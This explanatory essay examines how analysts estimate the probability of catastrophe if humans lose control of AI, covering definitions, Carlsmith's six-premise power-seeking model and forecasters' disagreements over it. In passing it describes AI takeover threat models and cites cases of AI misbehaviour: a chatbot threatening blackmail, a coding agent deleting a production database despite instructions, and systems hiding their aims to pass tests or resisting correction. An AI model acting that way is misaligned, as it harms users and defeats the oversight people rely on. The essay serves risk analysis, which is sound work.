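# Estimating the probability of catastrophe if humans lose control of AI

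## What does the probability of catastrophe given loss of control mean?

The probability of catastrophe given loss of control is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be if humans could no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems they had built. Analysts write it as P(C|L), where C is the catastrophe, L is the loss of control, and the bar means "given". It does not measure how likely loss of control is. Someone could think loss of control is a remote possibility but would almost certainly lead to catastrophe, or expect it within the decade but think humanity would avoid catastrophe.

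Humans have never lost control of AI on the scale that worries people, so the probability of catastrophe given loss of control has to be estimated by judgement rather than from past cases. The estimate also depends to a surprising degree on exactly what counts as loss of control and what counts as catastrophe.

### What the terms cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a survey of the science of AI risk by over 30 writers, with guidance from more than 100 experts. In its loss of control scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Everyday misbehaviour by chatbots falls well short of this. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the writers judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to bring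 about such a scenario. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are, and some take seriously the possibility of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Misalignment is different from loss of control. An AI system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. The same survey describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. Nobody intended that output, so the system was misaligned, but people lost little, if any, control. Conversely, a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and the system would then be doing what that person wanted. So an estimate of the probability of catastrophe given misalignment can't be used as an estimate of P(C|L), or vice versa.

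In an AI takeover, the strongest form of loss of control, AI systems rather than humans decide what happens in the world. Humans can also lose control without a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that enough disruption from AI could take this ability away from people without any AI system gaining it.

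*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) groups three outcomes under existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's potential. They are extinction, where no humans remain; a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover; and disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of power over its own future, with or without deaths. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild and kept their say over the future.

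Some definitions of "catastrophe" (C) require human extinction, while others include much less severe outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. An estimate of P(C|L) is close to useless unless it specifies which definition it uses.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

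Chin's paper also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. In the sudden version, a single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than any human and carries out plans that people can't stop. In Chin's example, superintelligence leads to bioweapons and drones, and then to human extinction. In the gradual version, many AI systems spread through the economy, small disruptions accumulate, and society loses resilience until a critical event makes it collapse.

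The paper's historical analogies end very differently. For sudden loss of control, Chin picks the Chilean military's coup of September 1973, which was followed by 17 years of dictatorship. For gradual loss of control, the analogy is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from US stock markets before they rebounded in less than half an hour. If the crash counts as a small loss of control, it ended in recovery, and any estimate of P(C|L) has to account for that possibility.

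Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of the slow route. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought to function. As AI replaces that labour, this need disappears, and people lose much of the leverage they have through wages, votes and purchases. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, where people stay comfortable but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks rich by economic measures. They consider both bad, and call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe even if nobody sets out to seize power.

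*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios, including this one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters for P(C|L) because, if progress stalled, the process might stop halfway, with humans weaker than before but still able to reverse it. Whether this halfway state counts as L depends on how L is defined.

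Loss of control can also be hard to date. A coup happens at an identifiable time, but during a slow handover two people could watch the same events and disagree for years about whether loss of control had occurred.

### The conditional probability and its neighbours

The formula is a division:

P(C|L) = P(L and C) / P(L)

The probability of catastrophe given loss of control is the joint probability, meaning the chance that both occur, divided by the chance that loss of control occurs. It is defined only if the chance of loss of control is above zero.

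Suppose an analyst puts P(L) at 0.20, P(C|L) at 0.50, and P(C|not L), the probability of catastrophe if humans keep control, at 0.05. Consider 1,000 possible futures that the analyst thinks are equally likely. Humans lose control in 200 of them, and 100 of those end in catastrophe. Humans keep control in the other 800, and 40 of those still end in catastrophe, for example from a nuclear war or a pandemic that someone started on purpose.

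| Quantity (illustrative) | Futures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: catastrophe, supposing loss of control | 100 of 200 | 0.50 |
| Joint: loss of control and catastrophe | 100 of 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 140 of 1,000 | 0.14 |
| Inverse conditional: loss of control, supposing catastrophe | 100 of 140 | 0.71 |

The 0.50, the 0.10 and the 0.71 are all calculated by dividing the same 100 futures by the size of a different group. A headline writer could truthfully use any of the three for "AI catastrophe", and readers would get very different impressions of one analyst's opinion.

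The inverse conditional, P(L|C), is the easiest quantity to confuse with P(C|L). It is the probability that humans had lost control of AI, given that the catastrophe happened. Someone who thinks that only loss of control could wipe out humanity would put P(L|C) at 1 for extinction, but might still put the chance of extinction given loss of control at one in a hundred. These estimates are consistent because the first depends on what else could cause extinction and the second on what else could follow loss of control.

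P(C|L) includes every future in which both events happen, in any order and for any reason, so none of these numbers shows that loss of control caused the catastrophe. Suppose the background dangers in the example are the same with or without loss of control. Then about 10 of the 200 futures (5%) would have ended in catastrophe anyway, and the other 90 catastrophes would not have happened without loss of control.

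P(C|L) could be high even if the AI systems that humans lose control of do little of the killing. For example, a great war might kill hundreds of millions of people and also push governments into hastily handing weapons to AI systems, which they then lose control of. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that their own formula, for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe leads to a permanent endpoint, is "neither a numerical estimate nor a causal demonstration", and they ask for a separate account of how one event contributes to the other.

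### How the definition of L changes the answer

Suppose two analysts agree that the joint probability of loss of control and catastrophe is 0.10. The first defines loss of control loosely, including serious but fixable incidents, and puts its probability, P(L), at 0.60. The second counts only losses that would be extremely hard to reverse, and puts P(L) at 0.12.

Loose: 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17

Strict: 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83

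Two analysts could give very different probabilities of catastrophe given loss of control even if they agree on how likely every possible future is and differ only over which futures count as catastrophes.

The example assumes that none of the extra futures under the loose definition contain a catastrophe, which is a bit optimistic. If 5% of them ended in catastrophe, the loose joint probability would rise to 0.124 and the loose conditional to 0.21, still far below 0.83.

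P(C|L) can depend heavily on how L is defined. If the definition is so loose that L is certain to happen, or has already happened, then P(L) is 1 and P(C|L) equals P(C), the plain probability of catastrophe. A strict enough definition makes catastrophe part of L. For example, if L means permanent disempowerment and C includes permanent disempowerment, then P(C|L) is 1 by definition, whatever the facts about AI.

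Published definitions come close to both extremes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They note that this arguably happens already. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats even a chatbot getting around a guardrail as technically a loss of control event. Under definitions like these, P(L) is at or near 1.

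Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their summary links it to human extinction. So the probability of extinction is 1 given strict loss of control and practically 0 given deviation. This works for sorting incidents, which is the scheme's purpose, but a question about "loss of control" can't be answered until someone specifies the degree.

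The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control falls between the extremes. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues observed that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 chapter changed the definition slightly to include cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. Under this definition, humans can regain control after losing it, so P(C|L) is an empirical question.

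The Apollo team's literature review covered 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios, 12 of which the team judged concrete enough to put an economic cost on. Four of the 12 end in extinction. That one in three share reflects which scenarios writers chose to describe, so it shouldn't be read as P(C|L). The team also suspects that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is so easy to calculate, and they offer no estimate of likelihood.

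The definition of L also has to specify *whose* control is lost. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a company might lose control of a model while a government can still cut the power to the data centre. L has then occurred from the developer's perspective but not from humanity's. The probability of catastrophe given L would be very different under these two definitions.

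### Three rules that any set of estimates must obey

Probability theory can't tell anyone what P(C|L) is. It can catch people who contradict themselves, and three rules do most of this work.

*Probabilities over a partition sum to 1.* A partition is a list of outcomes that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. An illustrative partition of what might follow loss of control, with invented numbers:

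- humans regain control: 0.35
- some AI systems stay out of reach, but humanity keeps power over its future: 0.15
- permanent disempowerment, with civilization intact and people alive: 0.30
- irreversible collapse, with survivors: 0.05
- extinction: 0.15

The last three entries make up existential catastrophe, and their probabilities add to 0.50, the same P(C|L) as in the worked example. The three existential endpoints in Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme can overlap, since an extinct humanity has also lost its influence, so adding their separate probabilities would count some futures twice. To avoid this, the disempowerment and collapse entries above specify that some people survive.

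Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so its probability given loss of control can't exceed the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control. Similarly, the joint probability that humans lose control of AI and then go extinct can't exceed the probability of extinction from any cause, so estimates of 10% for the first and 5% for the second are inconsistent.

*The law of total probability* adds up the routes to an event:

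P(C) = P(C|L) × P(L) + P(C|not L) × P(not L)

In the worked example this is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.14. The second term is easy to forget. Sienicki and Sienicki include a similar term for existential outcomes that occur without a prior catastrophe, and they insist that anyone who drops it must explicitly assume that its probability is zero.

The law also gives a quick way to check whether published estimates are consistent. P(C) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between them. Suppose someone puts the chance of losing control at 40%, the chance of catastrophe given loss of control at 50%, and the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%. The first two numbers imply a 20% chance of catastrophe through loss of control alone, which is more than the overall 10%, so at least one of the three must change.

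### Whose probability is it, and why ask for it?

All of these are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. They differ from the probability that a die shows a six, which anyone can check by rolling the die a few thousand times.

The traditional way to define this probability is with a bet. Someone whose P(C|L) is 0.50 would accept either side of an even bet on catastrophe, with all stakes refunded if loss of control never occurs. The refund makes the probability conditional on loss of control. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so the bet explains what the number means but gives no way to check it.

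The best-known subjective number is p(doom), shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It is usually unconditional, so it is more like the 0.14 in the example than the 0.50. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating it. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. If doom includes loss of control, then L is itself doom and the conditional probability is again 1. Scribner also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who recently gave a figure of 10% to 20% and said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

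Splitting the estimate up, as Joseph Carlsmith does in his report on power-seeking AI, helps partly because several smaller judgements that have to fit together are easier to examine than a gut feeling about one big question. Two people who both put the joint probability of loss of control and catastrophe at 10% may disagree about nearly everything else. One may think loss of control is likely but survivable, and the other that it is unlikely but lethal. Each should therefore look for, and be persuaded by, different evidence.

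Separating P(L) from P(C|L) also matters for deciding what to do, because different measures target each probability. Alignment research, testing and limits on what AI systems may access mainly aim to lower P(L). Other work assumes that prevention has failed and aims to lower P(C|L). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for instance, deals only with response and resilience. It proposes measures like circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, and escalating responses for AI systems that actively resist.

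In the illustrative example, halving P(L) from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from 0.14 to 0.095. Halving P(C|L) from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers it slightly more, to 0.09, because a future that avoids loss of control still faces the 5% background risk. Both calculations assume that the intervention changes one number and leaves the others alone, a causal claim that could easily be false. They also assume that L is defined so that catastrophe can still be avoided after loss of control. If loss of control is defined as extinction, P(C|L) is always 1, and the estimate could not show any benefit from emergency planning.

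## What numbers do published threat models give, and does multiplying steps distort them?

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could bring about a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, presents a threat model, and many later estimates are based on it or on objections to it. It covers only the scenario in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, leaving humanity permanently disempowered by 2070.

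The argument has six premises about what he calls APS systems. These systems are *advanced* (better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking), they *plan* in pursuit of objectives, and they are *strategically aware*, meaning they understand what they would gain from having power over people. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

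| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
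| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### The reasons behind the six numbers

Carlsmith bases the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research. He gives 80% to the second premise because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do that work instead.

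The third premise is harder. A system that would never seek power looks very difficult to build, but the premise only requires good behaviour in the circumstances a system actually meets. Developers can restrict what a system can do, and testing should catch many problems. A system could pass the tests by hiding its aims, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody noticed the deception. However, developers may overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or release it knowing the risk because a competitor is about to do the same.

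The $1 trillion in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give some warning first, and companies have obvious reasons to avoid a mistake that large, but he doubts that all of them will be careful enough.

A trillion dollars of damage is still far from the disempowerment of humanity. After a disaster, governments might pass laws, ban some systems or reach international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to cut back on nuclear power. These responses could fail if AI capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from earlier failures, or if safer systems can't compete with riskier ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well for a long time after release and misbehave only once civilization is already in trouble.

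The last premise is nearly true by definition, since it is hard to see how losing all power forever would not be a drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some of the definitions in the previous section include it automatically. The main reason to reject the premise is the belief that the AI systems in charge would create a good future anyway, and whether that future would be good is at least as much a question about ethics as about AI. The premise can hold even if nobody dies, so the chance of mass death after a takeover needs a separate estimate.

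Carlsmith says to hold these numbers lightly. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to above 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Modest changes could produce such an increase, since raising the two 40% premises to 57% each would double the product.

### Finding P(C|L) in the chain

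The 5% is a joint probability, and much of it reflects doubt about whether anyone will build the systems. Calculating the probability of catastrophe given loss of control requires deciding which premise counts as loss of control.

If L means that power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, only the last two premises remain, and P(C|L) is 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. If L means permanent disempowerment, only the last premise remains, and P(C|L) is 95%. Both figures come from the same person's estimates, and both are far above 5%.

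If AI improves enough to show that APS systems are feasible, and nothing else changes, the product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, while the 38% and the 95% stay the same.

### How the reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve people reviewed the report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They first answered alone, then argued on a shared platform and updated their forecasts. The figures below are the superforecasters' median final answers.

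The last column is the product of the probabilities for premises 5 and 6, which is the chance of existential catastrophe once power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. The table leaves out two reviewers because Nate Soares used different steps, and an anonymous reviewer skipped one premise and gave most of the other answers only as bounds.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1tn damage | 5. Disempowered | 6. Catastrophe | Overall | 5 × 6 |
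|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 93% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 45% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 63% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 38% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 40% |
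| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 63% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | – |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 23% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.5% |

The reviewers' highest and lowest overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million. Most of that gap comes from one of them, the philosopher David Thorstad, who wanted a positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

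In the table, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their numbers and 21% on his. But they thought a trillion-dollar failure was less than half as likely as he did, and they gave disempowerment 5% against his 40%. That eightfold difference is the largest on any premise. So the superforecasters mostly thought that humanity would cope if alignment failed, not that alignment would be easy.

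The reviewers disagreed about the same point. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems jointly deceived people for a long time. He expected competition among many actors, better cybersecurity, control over computing power, and other AI systems to help. Daniel Kokotajlo listed ways the warnings might never come and expected governments to respond badly if they did. Apart from Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty, the reviewers disagreed at least as much about disempowerment as about any other premise.

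Forecasters can give similar overall probabilities while disagreeing sharply about individual steps. The anonymous reviewer in the table gave 2% overall and the superforecasters gave 1%. But if a trillion-dollar failure had already happened, the reviewer put the probability of existential catastrophe at 63%, while the superforecasters put it at 2%.

The superforecasters also gave only 40% to the final premise, which is nearly a definition. The report's author replied that this premise was largely philosophy, which gave him less reason to defer to people whose skill is forecasting. That seems fair, but by the same reasoning his own 95% isn't a forecast either. Their other answers changed his views somewhat, but not a lot, because he hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to events decades away.

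### Estimates that start from AGI

Some forecasters leave out the first step and assume that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) already exists. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran an essay contest about its own beliefs, including its estimate of P(misalignment x-risk|AGI). This is the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070. The fund put it at 15% and said it would treat a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change of mind.

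The superforecasters answered a similar question. Supposing AGI by 2070, they gave 6% to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

| Source | Supposing that | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | nothing | 5%, later over 10% |
| Carlsmith | APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 8% (calculated) |
| Carlsmith | power-seeking AI has done $1 trillion of damage | 38% (calculated) |
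| Carlsmith | AI has permanently disempowered humanity | 95% |
| Superforecasters | nothing | 1% |
| Superforecasters | AGI exists by 2070 | 6% (by 2200) |
| Superforecasters | power-seeking AI has done $1 trillion of damage | 2% (calculated) |
| Future Fund | AGI exists by 2070 | 15% (at any time) |

Unless the table gives another date, these figures are probabilities of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070. The 6% and the 15% are the most comparable, and they differ by a factor of 2.5. The superforecasters' 6% and 2% seem to be in the wrong order, since a trillion-dollar AI disaster should make catastrophe more likely than the mere existence of AGI does. This is awkward even though the two questions have different deadlines and define the AI differently, and medians from a group don't have to be consistent with each other.

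The Future Fund's 15% is the probability of catastrophe given AGI, not given loss of control. Dividing it by the chance of losing control once AGI exists gives P(C|L). If that chance were 30%, P(C|L) would be 50%, and if it were 60%, P(C|L) would be 25%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying six probabilities below 1 tends to give a small number, and some of the report's critics think this is mostly why its estimate was 5%.

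The complaint that multiplying steps distorts an estimate is usually called the "multiple-stage fallacy", a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. His main example was an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave him a 74% chance.

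Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely, because people make three mistakes. They don't update the probabilities of later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They ignore other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can push the estimate towards zero by listing more stages. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do this.

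This one missed forecast is weak evidence that multiplying steps distorts estimates, because two-percent events sometimes happen and Yudkowsky picked the example after the forecast had failed. Still, the forecaster gave every stage a flat 50%, and seems not to have considered what winning the first four would reveal about the candidate.

The multiplication itself is fine. For any four steps,

P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1 and 2) × P(4|1, 2 and 3)

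is a theorem, and no psychological finding could make it false. If the answer is wrong, the numbers that went into it are wrong.

An invented example shows how multiplying the probabilities of steps can distort an estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is basically uncontrollable, in which case each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise AI is basically manageable and each step has a 10% chance. At the outset, each step has a 50% chance overall. But if the first step happens, AI is probably uncontrollable, and the second step becomes much more likely.

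| Step (illustrative) | No updating | Updating halfway | Updating fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Product | 6% | 16% | 33% |

The correct answer is 33%. A forecaster who ignores the earlier steps gets 6%, and one who understands the problem but adjusts their estimate only half as far as they should gets 16%.

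Yudkowsky thinks people under-update in this way even when they know better, because imagining a surprise is different from experiencing it. His second example, which he considers far worse than Silver's, is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman multiplied the probabilities of a long list of steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman gave the freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, something unexpected must have happened, perhaps cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, and that would also make the technology for reviving people more likely.

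Kaufman defended the method reasonably well against the general charge, both in his reply to Yudkowsky and on his own blog in Kaufman (2016), *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He said that all his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out the alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also disliked the suggestion that his scepticism was motivated, and wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

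### Does it apply to Carlsmith's six steps?

Carlsmith discusses the objection in the report. He raised some later probabilities on the assumption that earlier premises were true. For example, he says that supposing premises 2 and 3 makes a high-impact failure a lot more likely. Outsiders can't tell whether he raised them enough.

He also tried rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to deployed systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This agreement would be good evidence if someone else had chosen the numbers, but he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He admits the exercise probably does little to remove the bias.

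He agrees with the critics that catastrophe could also come by other routes. Someone without a strong incentive might still build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or accidentally release a system that never looked attractive to deploy. The product is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for these routes, which would leave the estimate in the same range.

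A preference for moderate numbers can make the product too low or too high. If the right answer is 95% for each of six steps, the product is 74%, and a timid forecaster who says 85% each time gets 38%. That is the error Yudkowsky has in mind. But if a step really has a 1% chance and the forecaster won't go below 5%, the product is five times too high. Whether the method understates the risk therefore depends on whether the true probabilities are mostly high or include a few very low ones, which is what the reviewers were originally arguing about.

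The six-step format doesn't always produce a low number either. Eli Lifland got 30% with it, and Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%. Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage worry, then gave an overall probability of 65%. He is the only person in the table whose overall probability is far from the product of his step answers.

### Turning the argument around

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He objects partly to the structure of the argument, in which humanity survives if any one of six premises is false. He thinks humanity survives only if everything goes right.

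His own version has three steps. He gave 85% to APS systems being feasible, 95% to something like the alignment premise, and 95% to existential catastrophe from the misaligned systems that people then deploy, which multiply to about 77%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses the two authors as its standard example of the difference between a conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires all of several conditions, and a disjunctive model, in which any one of them is enough.

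Carlsmith's appendix includes "positive" versions of his argument that describe how things could go well. These negate each of the original premises, so a single success is still enough to prevent catastrophe. They don't answer Soares, who wants a list of things that must *all* succeed for catastrophe to be avoided.

A model's structure greatly affects its estimate, even when the individual probabilities are the same. Suppose four things must all happen for humanity to survive, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it. Humanity's chance of survival is then 24%. If instead any one of four safeguards is enough, and each has a 70% chance of holding even if the others have failed, the chance of survival is more than 99%.

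The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many ways for something to happen can bias an estimate upward, just as multiplying many steps can bias it downward. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance of at least one is 65%. If the right number for each route was 2%, the answer should have been 18%. A motivated pessimist has as much reason to add routes as a motivated sceptic has to add steps.

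Lifland makes the related but more specific complaint that the six premises lead people to picture one dangerous system and ask whether humans could stop it. He thinks it is better to ask whether the world can reach a stable position in which *nobody* releases a system that disempowers humanity. He compares these positions to the "win conditions" in a strategy board game. Framing the question this way makes it harder to overlook the number of developers. For example, if 20 developers each independently have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is only 36%.

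The reply to Lifland was that estimating the chance of a *good* future would mean considering human misuse, unrelated risks and mediocre futures, which were outside the report's scope. The reply included a concession that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state where nobody deploys such systems. Lifland agreed that the wider question was harder, but said that even avoiding obvious catastrophes depends on knowing which situations are stable.

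This part of the dispute depends on whether warning shots work, which better arithmetic can't settle. If one scary failure makes every government and company change course, then a single success removes much of the danger and the conjunctive model is roughly right. If each new developer can restart the danger, then Soares and Lifland are closer to the truth. Carlsmith reasonably points out that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do need many things to happen. Asking for one overall number doesn't avoid the problem, because it only hides the steps from the forecaster.

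### How one survey produced both 1.6% and 9.6%

One entry in the Future Fund's contest argued the opposite, that people who multiply steps end up too worried. Its author, a health economist, gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, roughly a tenth of the fund's figure.

The data came from 42 readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. They answered a version of the six-premise model that assumed the invention of AGI. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a respondent at random separately for each step and multiplied their answers. The method comes from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

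About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The results are lopsided because a single very low probability makes the whole product low, and the other steps can't raise it, since each multiplies it by at most 1.

The 1.6% is the *geometric mean of the odds* of these results. Calculating it means converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds, taking the nth root for n results, and converting back into a probability. For two forecasts of 0.1% and 20%, this gives 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 10%. Lowering the first forecast to 0.01% would reduce the geometric mean to about 0.5% but barely change the arithmetic mean.

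The economist's 5,000 simulations had an arithmetic mean of about 9.6%. That is within the Future Fund's band of 7% to 35%, so it wouldn't have counted as a major change by the fund's standard.

Critics in the comments argued that the arithmetic mean was the right one, and for this purpose they seem to be correct. The essay describes its results as a spread of possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous. Under the law of total probability from the previous section, someone who doesn't know which world they are in should weight each world's risk by its probability and add the results, which gives an arithmetic mean.

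One critic gave an example with two coins. Coin A is fair, and coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. A player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is about how often the player would win over thousands of games, each with a newly chosen coin B. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who used that figure to decide which bets to take would turn down very good ones.

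The geometric mean has a proper use in combining several people's forecasts of the same event, where it has performed well in large tests. The economist defended it on those grounds but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the other mean. The essay's main point, that a single average hides the spread, is a good one, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe.

A second problem affects both averages. Picking a different respondent for each step assumes that a person's answers on different steps are unrelated, but people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. On every premise in the table of reviewers, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland are at or above Carlsmith, and Garfinkel is at or below him.

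A commenter's example with two forecasters illustrates the effect. One gives 10% to each of six steps and the other gives 99%, so their overall risks are one in a million and 94%. The average of those two overall risks is 47%. If their answers are instead mixed at random, step by step, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. Most of the mixed forecasts combine some of the optimist's 10% answers with some of the pessimist's 99% answers, which neither forecaster believes.

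The economist later checked this by multiplying each respondent's own answers together, which gave an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, a little above the fund's original 15%. The survey therefore gives about 17% when each person's answers are kept together, 9.6% when different people's answers are mixed, and 1.6% when the other average is also used. Missing answers may explain some of the first drop. Almost none of the fall from 17% to 1.6% reflects respondents' beliefs about AI.

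### Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

Forecasters often split questions into parts. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that the top forecasters did this constantly and didn't remember anyone finding it inaccurate. Another experienced forecaster, commenting on the six-premise report, said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Asking what else would have to be true usually lowers the estimate, and on geopolitical questions this makes it more accurate.

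If that's right, multiplying steps sometimes corrects an estimate that was too high, even though critics call this downward push a fallacy. But these are recollections, not controlled tests. The longest chain the second forecaster could remember using had four steps, and geopolitical questions often resolve quickly enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

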